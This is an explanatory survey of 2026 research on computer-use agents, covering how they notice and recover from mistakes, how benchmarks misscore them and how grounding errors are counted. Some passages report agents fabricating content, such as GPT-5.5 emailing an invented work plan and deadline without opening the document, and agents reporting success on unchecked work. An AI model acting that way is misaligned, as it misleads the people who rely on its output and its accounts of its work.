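Choosing the best of several attempts works when each attempt runs on its own copy of the system, but a traveller can't let an agent cancel a real booking five times and keep the best result. For tasks like that, Scout would have to flag the mistake during the run, before the agent presses "Yes". Rahman and colleagues suggest this use, but their experiments cover only finished runs. Because Scout reads text, it would also need further training to judge clicks on screenshots.

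### How the kinds of failure change with length

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by either inserting extra steps that the agent couldn't skip or joining several tasks into one. They tested agents based on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, in operating systems, in databases and with simulated robots. As tasks got longer, success declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply. On websites, the sharp drop came after very little lengthening.

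The drop alone doesn't show that mistakes spread. An agent that completes each of three tasks 60% of the time will complete all three only 22% of the time, even if a mistake in one has no effect on the others. The types of failure are more informative. An AI judge sorted the failures into seven types, three of which Wang and colleagues regard as typical of long tasks.

| Type of failure | Mainly in long tasks | Example on a website |
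|---|---|---|
| Environment | no | A page loads slowly, and the agent acts on one person's profile while believing it has reached another's |
| Instruction | no | Asked for a product detail that the site doesn't list, the agent makes one up |
| False assumption | no | The agent enters an invented name in a form, despite an instruction not to |
| Planning | no | Looking for the most popular answer, the agent leaves the list sorted by date |
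| Forgetting | yes | The agent filters for new products, but much later puts a refurbished one in the cart |
| Accumulated errors | yes | A click fails, and the agent repeats it step after step |
| Memory limit | yes | Earlier figures drop out of the context window before the agent has used them |

In the profile page example in the top row, the agent mistakes one screen for a similar one, then makes every later change to the wrong person's account until it checks the name. The forgetting example has a different cause. The instruction to buy a new product was still in the agent's context, so a larger memory would not have helped, but a reminder of the user's conditions just before checkout might have.

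Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgetting increasingly dominate as tasks get longer, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their main chart compares the four settings rather than tasks of different lengths, so it supports the claim about length only indirectly. The labels are also less certain than the judge's agreement with a human annotator suggests (a kappa of 0.84 on 40 runs). Two human experts agreed less with each other (0.61), so the judge may have matched one person's reading of the categories.

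*OSWORLD 2.0* describes a similar pattern among stronger agents on graphical desktops. They handled individual clicks well but lost track of conditions in the instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, and submitted their work without checking it. In the expense task, Opus 4.7 correctly gathered much of the evidence across several applications but no longer had the exact daily allowances and attachments right when it submitted the claim.

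## Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

An agent that has opened the details page of the Miramar's 12 May stay by mistake can still complete the task if it detects that something is wrong, identifies the click that caused it, returns to the list of bookings, and cancels the 21 May stay. An agent can do some of this and still fail. It may see the wrong date but blame a slow page, or go back to the list but click the wrong card again. In OSWorld 2.0, recovery and repair took up less than 7% of every model's activity, and the final scores don't show which of these abilities was missing.

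### Why a wrong screen can pass for the right one

An agent can detect a mistake by comparing the screen it expected with the one it got. In *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the agent ends each step by writing down the change it expects and begins the next by judging whether the last action succeeded. If the screen hasn't changed, the agent works out why, locates the target again and retries.

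This works for a click on empty background, which leaves the screen unchanged. On the Miramar's website, however, the wrong click opens a page with the layout and buttons that the agent expected. If the agent predicted that "the booking's details will open", the prediction would come true, and it would fail only if it included the date.

A similar page also provides too little evidence to overturn a confident belief, as in the earlier example of the closed menu. If the agent is 95% sure it clicked the right card, and what it notices on the new page is only twice as likely after a wrong click, it should still be about 90% sure.

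Some mistakes don't show on the screen. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports that agents often stop once the interface looks right, without checking that the software has saved the change.

Finding the cause of a mistake is a separate problem from noticing it. *CUADebug* (2026) gives a model the record of a run and lets it open individual steps, each with screenshots from before and after the action. The prompt directs the model to suspicious steps, such as execution errors, steps that follow a failed one, and repeated actions. The misclick at the Miramar has none of these signs, and the steps after it would also look normal. The mistake would become apparent only when the traveller arrived at a hotel and had no room.

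### What going back can't restore

If the agent has only opened the wrong page, the browser's back button fixes the mistake. If it has also pressed "Yes" to cancel a hotel booking, the back button returns it to the earlier page but doesn't restore the booking, because the hotel's server has already deleted it. The agent could book the room again if it is still free, perhaps at a higher price, but it can't take back an email that a colleague has read.

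*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two real cases. In the first, GPT-5.5 had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, and instead made up a work plan and deadline and sent those. In the second, EvoCUA-32B, an open agent, counted nine award categories in a list of ten and ordered nine trophies.

Researchers can study such mistakes safely because they run the tasks on virtual machines. They can reset the machine to a saved copy and replay the agent's actions up to any point. An agent in ordinary use can't undo a mistake this way, because it has no saved copy of the hotel's server or the colleague's inbox to restore.

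### Taking over after a mistake

GUI-RobustEval, a May 2026 test described in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues), replays failed runs to measure recovery separately from the rest of the task. The researchers collected failed OSWorld runs from 12 agents. Experts found the step that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. In each test, software replays the run through the mistake and a set number of further steps. The agent under test then takes over, with the replayed steps in its history as if they were its own.

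The error depth is the number of further steps, either 0, 1, 3 or 5. The test has 1,216 cases, four times 304, which suggests that the same 304 failures appear at every depth. An AI judge also reads the agent's first written thought after the takeover and decides whether the agent recognises the mistake. The judge agreed with people at least 96% of the time.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Relative drop, 0 to 5 | Noticed the mistake |
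|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 39 | 65.4 |
| GPT 5.1 with JEDI-7B | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 48 | 34.6 |
| GPT 5.1 alone | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 52 | 33.9 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 43 | 50.3 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 64 | 5.9 |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 33 | 58.8 |

*Percentages. The depth columns give the share of tasks completed. The relative drops follow from the success rates. For OpenCUA-32B the paper prints 53%, which doesn't match its own figures.*

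Noticing a mistake and finishing the task are different abilities. GPT 5.1 noticed about a third of the mistakes with or without JEDI-7B, but with JEDI-7B it finished more than twice as many tasks at every depth. JEDI-7B handles the grounding, which means finding where on the screen to act, so GPT 5.1's low scores without it probably come largely from clicking in the wrong place.

Bu and colleagues suggest that success falls with depth because the software has moved further from the goal and because the record of wrong steps misleads the agent. Their design can't separate these two effects, since the screen and the history both change as depth increases. An experiment could separate them by giving the agent the same damaged screen with an accurate note of what went wrong.

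The paper also describes depth 0 in two ways, in one place as a takeover right after the mistake and in another as a takeover after only correct steps. If the depth-0 runs contain no mistake, the drop from depth 0 to depth 1 includes the harm from the mistake itself. The drop from depth 1 to depth 5 is the same under either description, and for Qwen3-VL-Plus it is 27%.

Recovery also depends on the kind of mistake. Averaged over five leading agents and all depths, the task completion rate was 43.1% after using the wrong button or menu item, 42.6% after an action that had no effect, and only 12.7% after working on the wrong file, column or slide. This fits the Miramar example, because a wrong menu usually looks wrong, while a wrong file may look much like the right one. But only 40 of the failures have the wrong-file label, and those tasks may have been harder in other ways.

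### Training on an agent's own mistakes

Agents may recover badly because they have had little practice. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *GUI-Reflection* that GUI models mostly learn from recordings with almost no errors. Even training that looks for errors may not teach recovery. In *SOLAR-RL*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that compares an agent's steps with an expert's, cuts the run off at the first invalid step, and gives positive rewards only for the steps before it. The agent learns what to avoid but doesn't practise continuing after a mistake.

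RoTS, short for Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis, generates that practice. Bu and colleagues applied it to 20,000 desktop tasks, in these steps:

1. An agent attempts the task four times from the same starting screen. The runs form a tree in which each node is a screen and each link is an action.
2. An AI judge sorts the runs into successes and failures.
3. On a successful branch, the system picks a fragile state, meaning a screen where the agent could easily have gone wrong. It resets the machine, replays the actions that led there, and lets the agent continue. This often produces a new mistake.
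4. On a failed branch, a second model looks for the error, using neighbouring branches for comparison, and writes advice on how to fix it. The system replays the run to the error and lets an agent continue with the advice.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 for 32 rounds, which brings the total to 68 runs per task.

To find fragile states, the system samples several actions at each screen and asks a critic model which are correct. If r is the share of correct actions, the fragility score is

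f = (1 − r) + c × √[ln(Vₚ + 1) / (V + 1)]

V is the number of times the system has branched from this screen, Vₚ is the same count for the previous screen, and c is 0.25. A screen where one sampled action in four is correct gets 0.75 from the first term, and a screen where three in four are correct gets 0.25. The second term shrinks each time the system branches from a screen, so the search doesn't keep returning to it.

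Critic models then remove the wrong steps and keep the correct ones, even from failed runs. The final training set has 800,000 steps, a tenth of which involve noticing and correcting an error. The earlier mistakes remain in the model's history, but it is trained to produce only the correct next step.

RoTS-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B trained on this data, completed an average of 47.4% of OSWorld-Verified tasks over four runs, and 33.8% in all four. The original model completed 3.9%, so most of the improvement must come from learning to operate a desktop at all. The result is high for an open model of its size, but Claude Fable 5 has since reached 86.0%.

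The effect of the recovery examples is clearer in a smaller experiment with 100,000 training steps and a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding them raised success after a mistake from 12.1% to 22.1%, but overall OSWorld success only from 18.5% to 21.4%. Most of the gain in recovery came from examples in which the agent finished the task within five steps of the error.

Training on too many recovery examples does harm. When they made up 30% of the data instead of 10%, success on OSWorld fell from 21.4% to 14.8%. An agent can also see errors that aren't there. On a shop page that hadn't finished loading, the RoTS model decided it was on the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from where it was.

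### When the fault surfaces much later

GUI-RobustEval gives the agent control at most five steps after a mistake. CUA-Recovery, from October 2026, raises that limit to 25. Hu and colleagues joined short office and shopping tasks into longer ones, so that a value the agent finds early, such as a quantity, becomes an input later. A program computes the correct value for every stage in advance, so the researchers can trace a failure to its cause without planting errors, but an agent in ordinary use has no such list of correct values.

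Across 619 failed runs by six agents, the error became evident a median of 17 steps after its cause. In 60% of the runs that contained clear evidence of the error, that evidence first appeared at the last step. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, but the error became evident only at step 43, when the agent reported success. Agents in this test keep only the last 20 screenshots, so by then Kimi-K3 no longer had the screenshot from step 3.

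The researchers turned these failures into 2,250 starting points, and each agent resumed from its own failures without a warning. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the mistakes at any depth, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts. Some of these tasks may have been impossible to complete by then, for instance because the agent had already sent an email or placed an order.

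An agent's success rate from a fresh start did not predict how often it noticed its own mistakes. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the original short tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of its mistakes, while OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% and noticed up to 26.1%. A stronger agent avoids the obvious mistakes, so Kimi-K3's remaining ones were probably subtler, and these rates don't show that it is worse at noticing.

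Noticing a mistake made little difference to the outcome, as Rahman and colleagues also found for agents in text terminals. On average, runs passed the final check 15.6% of the time when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only part of it. These pass rates aren't comparable with the 25.5% because the scoring differs. GPT-5.5 passed more than 31% of its single runs by this check, which would be impossible under the same scoring if at most 25.5% of its tasks had at least one success in three runs.

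GPT-5.5's completion rate was 20.1% at depth 0, 25.5% at depth 20 and 18.9% at depth 25, whereas completion in GUI-RobustEval fell steadily with depth. The cases change with depth, because later takeovers include only failures that stayed hidden long enough. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop at depth 25 to the loss of the screenshot that shows the mistake. That is plausible, but GPT-5.5 accounts for only 69 of the 2,250 starting points, or about 12 per depth, so a single case could explain the drop.

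The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 successful recoveries. The model produced these with hints about the earlier error, and the researchers then removed the hints from the training examples. After training, the model noticed 35.2% of its own mistakes, up from 19.9%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work raised this to 23.6%. On the short tasks from a fresh start, success rose from 9.2% to 24.5%, compared with 13.8% after the error-free training. But the model turned only 1.9% of its failures into complete successes, up from 0.2%.

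### Adding a check to an existing agent

Another approach is to add a check to an existing agent. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents GUI-Critic-R1, which evaluates each action before the agent carries it out. VisCritic (Qian, 2026) compares screenshots from before and after the action. BacktrackAgent (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also evaluates the result and, if it looks wrong, returns to the previous page and tries another action. BEAP-Agent (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) can go back several steps.

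| System | Test | Without | With | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Critic-R1 | Average of four tests | 27.2 | 31.0 | A further model call before each action |
| VisCritic | Average of the same four tests | 27.2 | 32.6 | 0.066 seconds per step, 6.2 billion parameters |
| BacktrackAgent | Mobile3M phone tasks | 48.5 | 54.1 | About twice the time per step |
| BEAP-Agent | OSWorld | 26.3 | 28.2 | 2.7 steps each time it goes back |

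*Success rates in percent. The two rows at the top come from Qian's tests on one agent, based on Qwen2.5-VL. The other gains are not comparable with them or with each other.*

VisCritic runs both screenshots through the same image encoder and subtracts one set of encodings from the other, patch by patch. It gives the most weight to the patches that changed most, combines the result with the text of the action and the task, and estimates the probability that the action succeeded. If this probability is below 50%, the harness can retry or go back. Qian didn't test the recovery step separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recovery.

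The method is weakest when screens are most alike. Qian acknowledges that it can miss small changes, such as a counter going from "3" to "4". The training data may contribute to this because it includes pairs of screenshots with a structural similarity above 0.98 as examples of actions that had no effect. A page on which one digit changes could easily exceed that threshold. Other examples of wrong results are screenshots from unrelated runs, which seldom resemble the right page as closely as one Miramar booking resembles another.

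BacktrackAgent fixed only a minority of the errors it detected. Out of every 100 actions on Mobile3M, about 19 were wrong. The detector flagged 8.5 of these, along with 2.8 correct ones. The agent then fixed 2.4 of the wrong actions but made 0.8 of the correct ones wrong, a net gain of 1.6 correct actions. This raised the success rate on multi-step tasks by 5.65 percentage points.

Almost all of that gain depended on showing the detector the real result of the action. When the detector received only the old screen with the planned action drawn on it, success rose by just 0.7 points. But Mobile3M consists of recorded app pages, so the agent can return to the previous page without undoing anything.

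Lu and colleagues observed that when an agent recognises an error in real software, the cause is often earlier than its last action. BEAP-Agent therefore treats the task as a search through a tree. It follows one path until a tracking model, GPT-4o, flags it as blocked. The agent then reverses its steps to an earlier screen, records the failed path, and makes a new plan that avoids it.

BEAP-Agent went back in 35.8% of OSWorld tasks, or about 130 of 369, and 65.5% of its attempts reached a sound state, apparently as judged by the tracking model itself. Yet the ability to go back added only about seven successes. Returning to a sound state evidently doesn't help much if the agent still can't find a way to finish the task.

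Going back or comparing screens doesn't help once the agent has pressed "Yes" on the wrong booking. Actions that can't be undone need to be checked beforehand, and *Look Before You Leap* gives deletions and payments as examples. The critic must then judge an action without seeing its result, and BacktrackAgent's experiment suggests this is a serious handicap. In Qian's tests, however, GUI-Critic-R1 did nearly as well as VisCritic, and slightly better on OSWorld (17.4% against 17.1%). The agent in those tests completed only 14.2% of OSWorld tasks without help, so the gains may not carry over to current models.

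An agent could also reserve the check for actions it can't undo. Pressing "Yes" at the undated Miramar dialog loses €12 on average. If the check caught half of the mistakes, running it before the click would save an average of €6, while running it afterward would save nothing.

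## What test scores show about these failures

Misreading a screen or acting on the wrong element causes between 3% and 90% of GUI agent failures, depending on the estimate. Most test scores can't narrow that range because they record only whether the task ended correctly.

### What a final-state score hides

For the Miramar task, a final-state check would inspect the hotel's records after the run and pass the agent if only the 21 May stay was gone. This works whatever route the agent took, and a program can easily repeat it over hundreds of tasks. But a failing result doesn't show whether the agent misread a date or made a stray click, and a pass can also mislead if the check doesn't verify something the user asked for.

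*ProBench*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of an agent told to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. An agent that sorts the results by price and one that picks a mouse at random both end on a purchase page showing a wireless mouse, so a judge that sees only that page passes both. A checker with access to the shop's prices would catch the wrong mouse, but people who test commercial apps rarely have it.

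ProBench has 149 phone tasks that can be judged from the final screen and 68 that can't, because they require particular steps. For those 68, an AI judge also receives a text description of each element the agent clicked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models, completed 45.6% of the 149 and 27.9% of the 68. Tasks with required steps may be harder, so the gap doesn't show how many failed attempts a final-screen check would have passed. The judge's verdicts were also right less often on these tasks, at 89.7% compared with 96.0% on the others.

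GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 completed none of the 217 tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor grounding, but Claude Sonnet 4 had a verified score of 43.9% on OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. A harness that misinterpreted the model's coordinates would also produce a score of zero, and a similar mismatch probably caused errors in GPT-5's clicks in AutoGUI-v2.

### Failures that were not failures

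In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 150 published runs that five tests had scored as failures. Two AI models labelled every run using its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

A review of 150 benchmark verdicts found that 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected the result. WebArena, for instance, failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. In the other seven, the task was impossible as set. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

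The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. On the 104 shared runs, the four labellers' individual estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often these tests pass an agent that did the task wrong.

The OSWorld runs came from the Verified edition, which XLANG Lab had already repaired, but 10 of those 57 verdicts were still wrong. Faulty tasks make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. If 2% of a test's tasks are impossible, they account for 4% of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but 14% of the failures of one that scores 86%.

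That left 122 genuine failures, excluding five unclear cases. Dong and colleagues attributed 39.3% of them to poor checking, 35.2% to planning and 13.9% to execution and grounding. The decisive error was a click in the wrong place or on the wrong control in only nine runs (7.4%). In the largest group, with 36 runs, the agent kept repeating an action that changed nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results".

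The audit counts such repetition as a checking failure, but an agent that doesn't notice an unchanged screen may be misreading it, and the audit's scheme has no separate category for misreading. If the agent misread the screen in all 36 runs, perception and aim together would account for 37% of the failures instead of 7%. The two AI models also agreed only moderately on causes (a kappa of 0.41).

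### Scoring every step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, with later subgoals depending on earlier ones. People labelled each step of recorded runs with the subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The researchers used these labels to choose an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then scored new runs by 14 models.

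Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks, compared with the 83.4% the paper gives for OSWorld. Stricter scoring can't account for the whole difference, because the tasks are also harder. They involve an average of 3.45 applications instead of 1.34, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. The comparison may also mix two models, since 83.4% is the OSWorld-Verified score R&D World's table lists for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro.

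Step labels show behaviour that a final score hides. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but went 59 steps in a row without progress. The labels also show how often each kind of action helped.

| Model | Clicks that made progress | Keyboard actions that made progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
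| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7 | 79.3 | 32.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 41.9 | 54.8 | 39.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0 | 78.2 | 28.9 |

*Percentages from OSWorld-Pro.*

Wang and colleagues single out MiniMax M3 and Kimi-K3 as poor at clicking. The evidence is stronger for MiniMax M3. Its keyboard actions helped twice as often as its clicks, and recordings show it missing the cross that closes a window. Kimi-K3 also did badly with the keyboard, so its problem may be deciding what to do, since even an accurate click on the wrong menu counts as no progress.

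A high rate of useful clicks did not guarantee a high rate of task completion. Qwen 3.8 27B made useful clicks almost as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but completed fewer tasks than Kimi-K3.

These results all depend on the judge. It agreed with people on whether a subgoal was complete 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second human. Even so, if its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one subgoal in about 42% of nine-subgoal tasks. It was much worse at judging whether a step made progress, with a macro-F1 score (which weights "yes" and "no" labels equally) of 74.7 out of 100, compared with 94.1 for people. The click figures depend on those progress labels, so a difference of a few points between models means little, though the gap between 39% and 87% is probably real.

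### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test runs the same task twice with one difference, so any change in the result comes from that difference or from chance. In StateAliasBench's strict pairs, the difference was the hidden state.

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing a page's appearance, using 390 steps on saved web pages. When instructions described each target by its position, GTA1-7B's answer flipped between right and wrong on 21.5% of the pairs of original and restyled pages. The flips in each direction nearly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by only 0.3 points, and restyling would seem harmless from the average alone. Zooming the page out to 70% lowered accuracy on the same instructions by 7.9 points.

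*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared whole runs with and without everyday disturbances such as pop-ups and slow loading. Even when an agent completed the task both times, turning one sequence of actions into the other took roughly 81 edits for every 100 steps. A test that checks only the final state would record both runs as passes. Two undisturbed runs would also differ somewhat, so the disturbances account for only part of the difference.

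### From 3% to 90%

The highest share comes from *EgoUseBench* (2026), where agents have to match an item on a website to something the user describes or shows. The lowest comes from *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone tasks for older adults. *AgentVQA* (2026) covers wrong answers to separate questions rather than whole runs, and *Plover* (2026) covers breakdowns that a user could repair. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) analyses one agent trained in five software environments. For *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), Tran, Koh and colleagues had people label failed phone runs by 13 agents.

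| Study | Failures examined | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoUseBench* | Website runs by four models | Failing to match a description to an item | 90.2 |
| *AgentVQA* | Wrong answers about web pages | Grounding | 78 |
| *Plover* | 26 repairable breakdowns | Selecting the wrong element | 46 |
| *GUI vs. CLI* | 80 desktop runs | Finding menus and controls | 38.7 |
| Tran and colleagues | 559 phone runs | Grounding | 34.7 |
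| *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* | One trained agent | Visual grounding | 11.9 |
| Dong and colleagues | 122 web and desktop runs | Wrong place or control | 7.4 |
| *ElderBench* | 63 phone runs | Visual or action execution | 3.2 |

*Percentages of the failures examined.*

Different software explains some of the spread. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, the same agent made grounding errors in a far larger share of WebForge tasks than OSWorld tasks. Tran and colleagues kept the user's goal fixed and changed only the app. The average success rate of 11 agents fell from 38.7% on the original apps to 27.3% on new ones. The mix of causes changed much less, with one AI judge attributing 42.2% of failures to grounding on the original apps and 46.7% on the new ones. Device type can't explain why two other studies report 34.7% and 3.2%, because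 both tested agents on phones.

Stronger models seem to make fewer clicking errors. In 2024 the best agent completed 12.24% of OSWorld tasks, and systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, reports that the test's makers named inaccurate grounding among the main causes of failure. By June 2026, *OSWORLD 2.0* was describing agents that handled clicks well but lost track of the instructions. But model strength doesn't explain the highest and lowest figures in the table. The 78% is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, and the 3.2% is for AutoGLM, which completed only about half of its tasks.

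Papers define grounding errors differently, so the same mistake can fall into different categories. Suppose a screen shows two booking cards for the Miramar, and an agent clicks "Cancel" on the upper one instead of the lower one. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* calls this a grounding error only if the agent's reasoning shows that it was aiming at the lower card. If it was aiming at the upper one, the error counts as misreading or faulty reasoning. *OSReward* (2026) likewise separates bad coordinates from misperception, and Bu and colleagues separate a missed click from work on the wrong target. Dong and colleagues count both a wrong control and wrong coordinates as grounding errors. The category in *EgoUseBench* is wider still, and could include an agent that misunderstood which booking the user meant.

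An error type's share of failures also depends on how many failures have other causes. In *ElderBench*, 36 of the 63 failures came from misunderstanding the request or the limits of what the agent could do. Without those 36, the two visual or action errors would be 7.4% of the failures instead of 3.2%.

Labellers disagree even when they use the same definitions. Tran and colleagues gave two AI judges the same failed runs and the same six categories. The judges agreed on the category for 25.9% of 4,525 runs, barely better than chance (kappa = 0.056). For almost every agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen3-VL-30B attributed most to grounding and execution. Qwen received at most six screenshots per run, which may explain part of the disagreement.

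Human labels don't settle whether grounding or planning causes more of the failures. In half of the app categories, annotators attributed 39% of failures to grounding and 15% to planning. In the other half, they attributed 29% to grounding and 45% to planning. Each category had its own annotator, so the difference may come from the apps or from the annotators.

The results also depend on which error is counted. If an agent misclicks, opens the wrong booking, overlooks the date and reports success, its first error is in grounding and its last is in checking. Dong and colleagues count the earliest error that made the run fail. In a case like this, they would count the grounding error, so their rule can't explain why they found so few.

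Error rates are higher when they include errors the agent repaired. *MatToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on materials science software, found at least one grounding error in about 30% of the runs its researchers inspected. The agent recovered in half of those runs, so counting only unrepaired errors would halve the rate. In one run where the agent didn't recover, it repeatedly misclicked similar toolbar icons and ended up with 19 open data grids and no steps left.

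### Removing a cause instead of labelling it

Researchers can avoid these disputes by fixing one weakness and counting how many failures disappear. Tran and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro twice, once letting the models choose where to click and once using a specialist grounding model to locate the elements.

| Success on new apps | Own clicks | Specialist grounding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, AndroidWorld tasks | 41.8 | 50.6 |
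| GPT-5.1, newly written tasks | 47.8 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AndroidWorld tasks | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, newly written tasks | 58.9 | 54.7 |

The average gain is 3.6 points, or about 7% of the failures. This figure is rough because one of the four results went down. It also leaves out much of this kind of failure, because the specialist makes its own mistakes and can't correct a planner that has misread the screen or asked for the wrong button.

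The same study gave five other agents a list of subgoals for each task, to try to remove planning errors. Success rose by 3.2 points in half of the app categories and fell by 3.5 points in the rest. This doesn't rule out planning errors as a cause of failure, because the model that wrote the lists had no access to the apps. Its lists could include a step such as saving a contact, but not which icon to press.

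## Training and tools for telling screens and elements apart

Most GUI agents learn from recordings of successful runs, according to *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026). Each example contains an instruction, a screen and the recorded action, and training makes the model more likely to produce that action. The example doesn't include the reason for the action. The reason often becomes visible only in the next screenshot, for instance when a tap opens the submenu needed for the task.

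Recordings also seldom contain two nearly identical screens that require different actions. Suppose that in 100 recordings of the Hotel Miramar's bookings page, the traveller clicks the upper card 98 times and the lower card twice. A model that ignores the dates and always picks the upper card is right 98% of the time. If it gives the upper card a probability of 98%, learning to read the dates would lower its average log loss on that page by only 0.14 bits. If such pages make up one training step in a thousand, the overall average loss would fall by only 0.00014 bits, so training does almost nothing to make the model read the dates.

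An agent can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt. *UI-Mate* (2026) gives its agent a written demonstration of a similar task, and warns that the agent may copy the next step without checking the screen. It therefore trains the agent with some demonstrations that fit the screen, some that partly conflict with it and some that are irrelevant. It also leaves steps out of demonstrations, so that the agent has to work out the missing actions from the screenshot.

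Among other training methods, HalluClear has the agent describe the screen before acting, RoTS has it continue from its own mistakes, and DUDE penalises a judge for approving deceptive clicks. None of these methods identifies in advance which screens an agent is likely to confuse.

### Repeating an action to see whether the result varies

*SCREENSEARCH* (Solodko and Wagle, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that looks for such screens by exploring desktop programs on many virtual machines and recording what each click or typed text leads to. In 5,524 machine-hours across 11 programs, ScreenSearch took about a million screenshots and sorted them into 31,146 distinct states.

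One method decides whether two screens are the same state by comparing their accessibility trees. It places each screen's elements on a grid and makes two lists, one of the control types in each cell and one of the text in each cell. For each kind of list, it divides the number of entries the two screens share by the number of distinct entries across both screens. The screens count as the same state if the two results average at least 0.93.

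This rule would merge the details pages of the Miramar's two bookings. If each page has 40 elements and only the date differs, the pages share 39 of 41 distinct texts and all their controls, and these two overlaps average about 0.98. ScreenSearch therefore groups screens that only look alike together with identical ones.

It then measures how much the results of the same action vary. For state s and action σ, the normalised entropy H̄ is 0 if the action always leads to the same next state and 1 if it leads to several states equally often. Let n_σ be the number of times the system has tried σ from s, and n the total for all actions. The average for the state is

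D(s) = Σ_σ (n_σ / n) × H̄(P(s′ | s, σ))

A few trials are weak evidence, so the final score starts at 0.5 and moves towards D(s) as trials accumulate:

u(s) = [n / (n + 20)] × D(s) + [20 / (n + 20)] × 0.5

Suppose the state is a blank note. The system pastes ten times and gets "12 May" five times and "21 May" five times. It also opens the File menu 30 times, always with the same result. Pasting has an entropy of 1 and opening the menu has an entropy of 0, so D(s) = 10/40 × 1 + 30/40 × 0 = 0.25. With 40 trials, u(s) = 40/60 × 0.25 + 20/60 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

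This note looks safer than an untried state, which scores 0.5, even though the result of pasting is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Opening the menu more often would lower the score further without making the paste more predictable. An agent deciding whether to press "Yes" in the Miramar's undated dialog would need the entropy for "Yes", since the average could be low just because "Go back" always works.

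### Hidden state, timing noise and probes

A high entropy score can have several causes. Solodko and Wagle reset Notepad to the same visible state with either "alpha" or "beta" on the clipboard, then pasted. The entropy was 1 across all 20 trials, but 0 among trials with the same clipboard text. In another test, they kept the starting condition fixed and delayed a clipboard update, so the paste sometimes came too early. The entropy over ten trials was 0.971, the value for a six-to-four split.

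The two tests produce nearly the same score, although the cause is hidden state in one and timing in the other. The researchers could tell the two causes apart only because they knew how each trial had started. *The GUI Is Not the State* avoids this problem by recording the true state separately and rejecting runs with unstable screenshots or failed actions. An agent exploring an unfamiliar program often has no separate record of the true state.

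Solodko and Wagle also checked 1,588 cases in which ScreenSearch had repeated an action from the same state in Notepad, File Explorer or LibreOffice Calc. Nearly all the variation was between recorded contexts. In File Explorer, for example, the entropy averaged 0.530 overall and 0.001 within a context. This suggests that timing noise was rare, but a context with only one trial can't show any variation.

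Once an agent knows that a screen is ambiguous, it can look for the missing fact. Solodko and Wagle call an action a probe only if it reveals information that improves a later choice, compared with a similar action that reveals nothing. In their test, the agent had to type the word that matched the hidden clipboard text. Without a probe, it was right in half of the runs. When it pasted the text, read it and pressed Undo, it was right in all 20 runs. Opening and closing the File menu was just as predictable as pasting and undoing, but the agent was still right only 50% of the time.

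In the Miramar example, pressing "Go back" and opening the 21 May booking is a probe, but opening the site's help page isn't, even if the page always loads the same way. Pressing "Yes" would also reveal which booking the dialog referred to, but by then it would be too late for the agent to choose.

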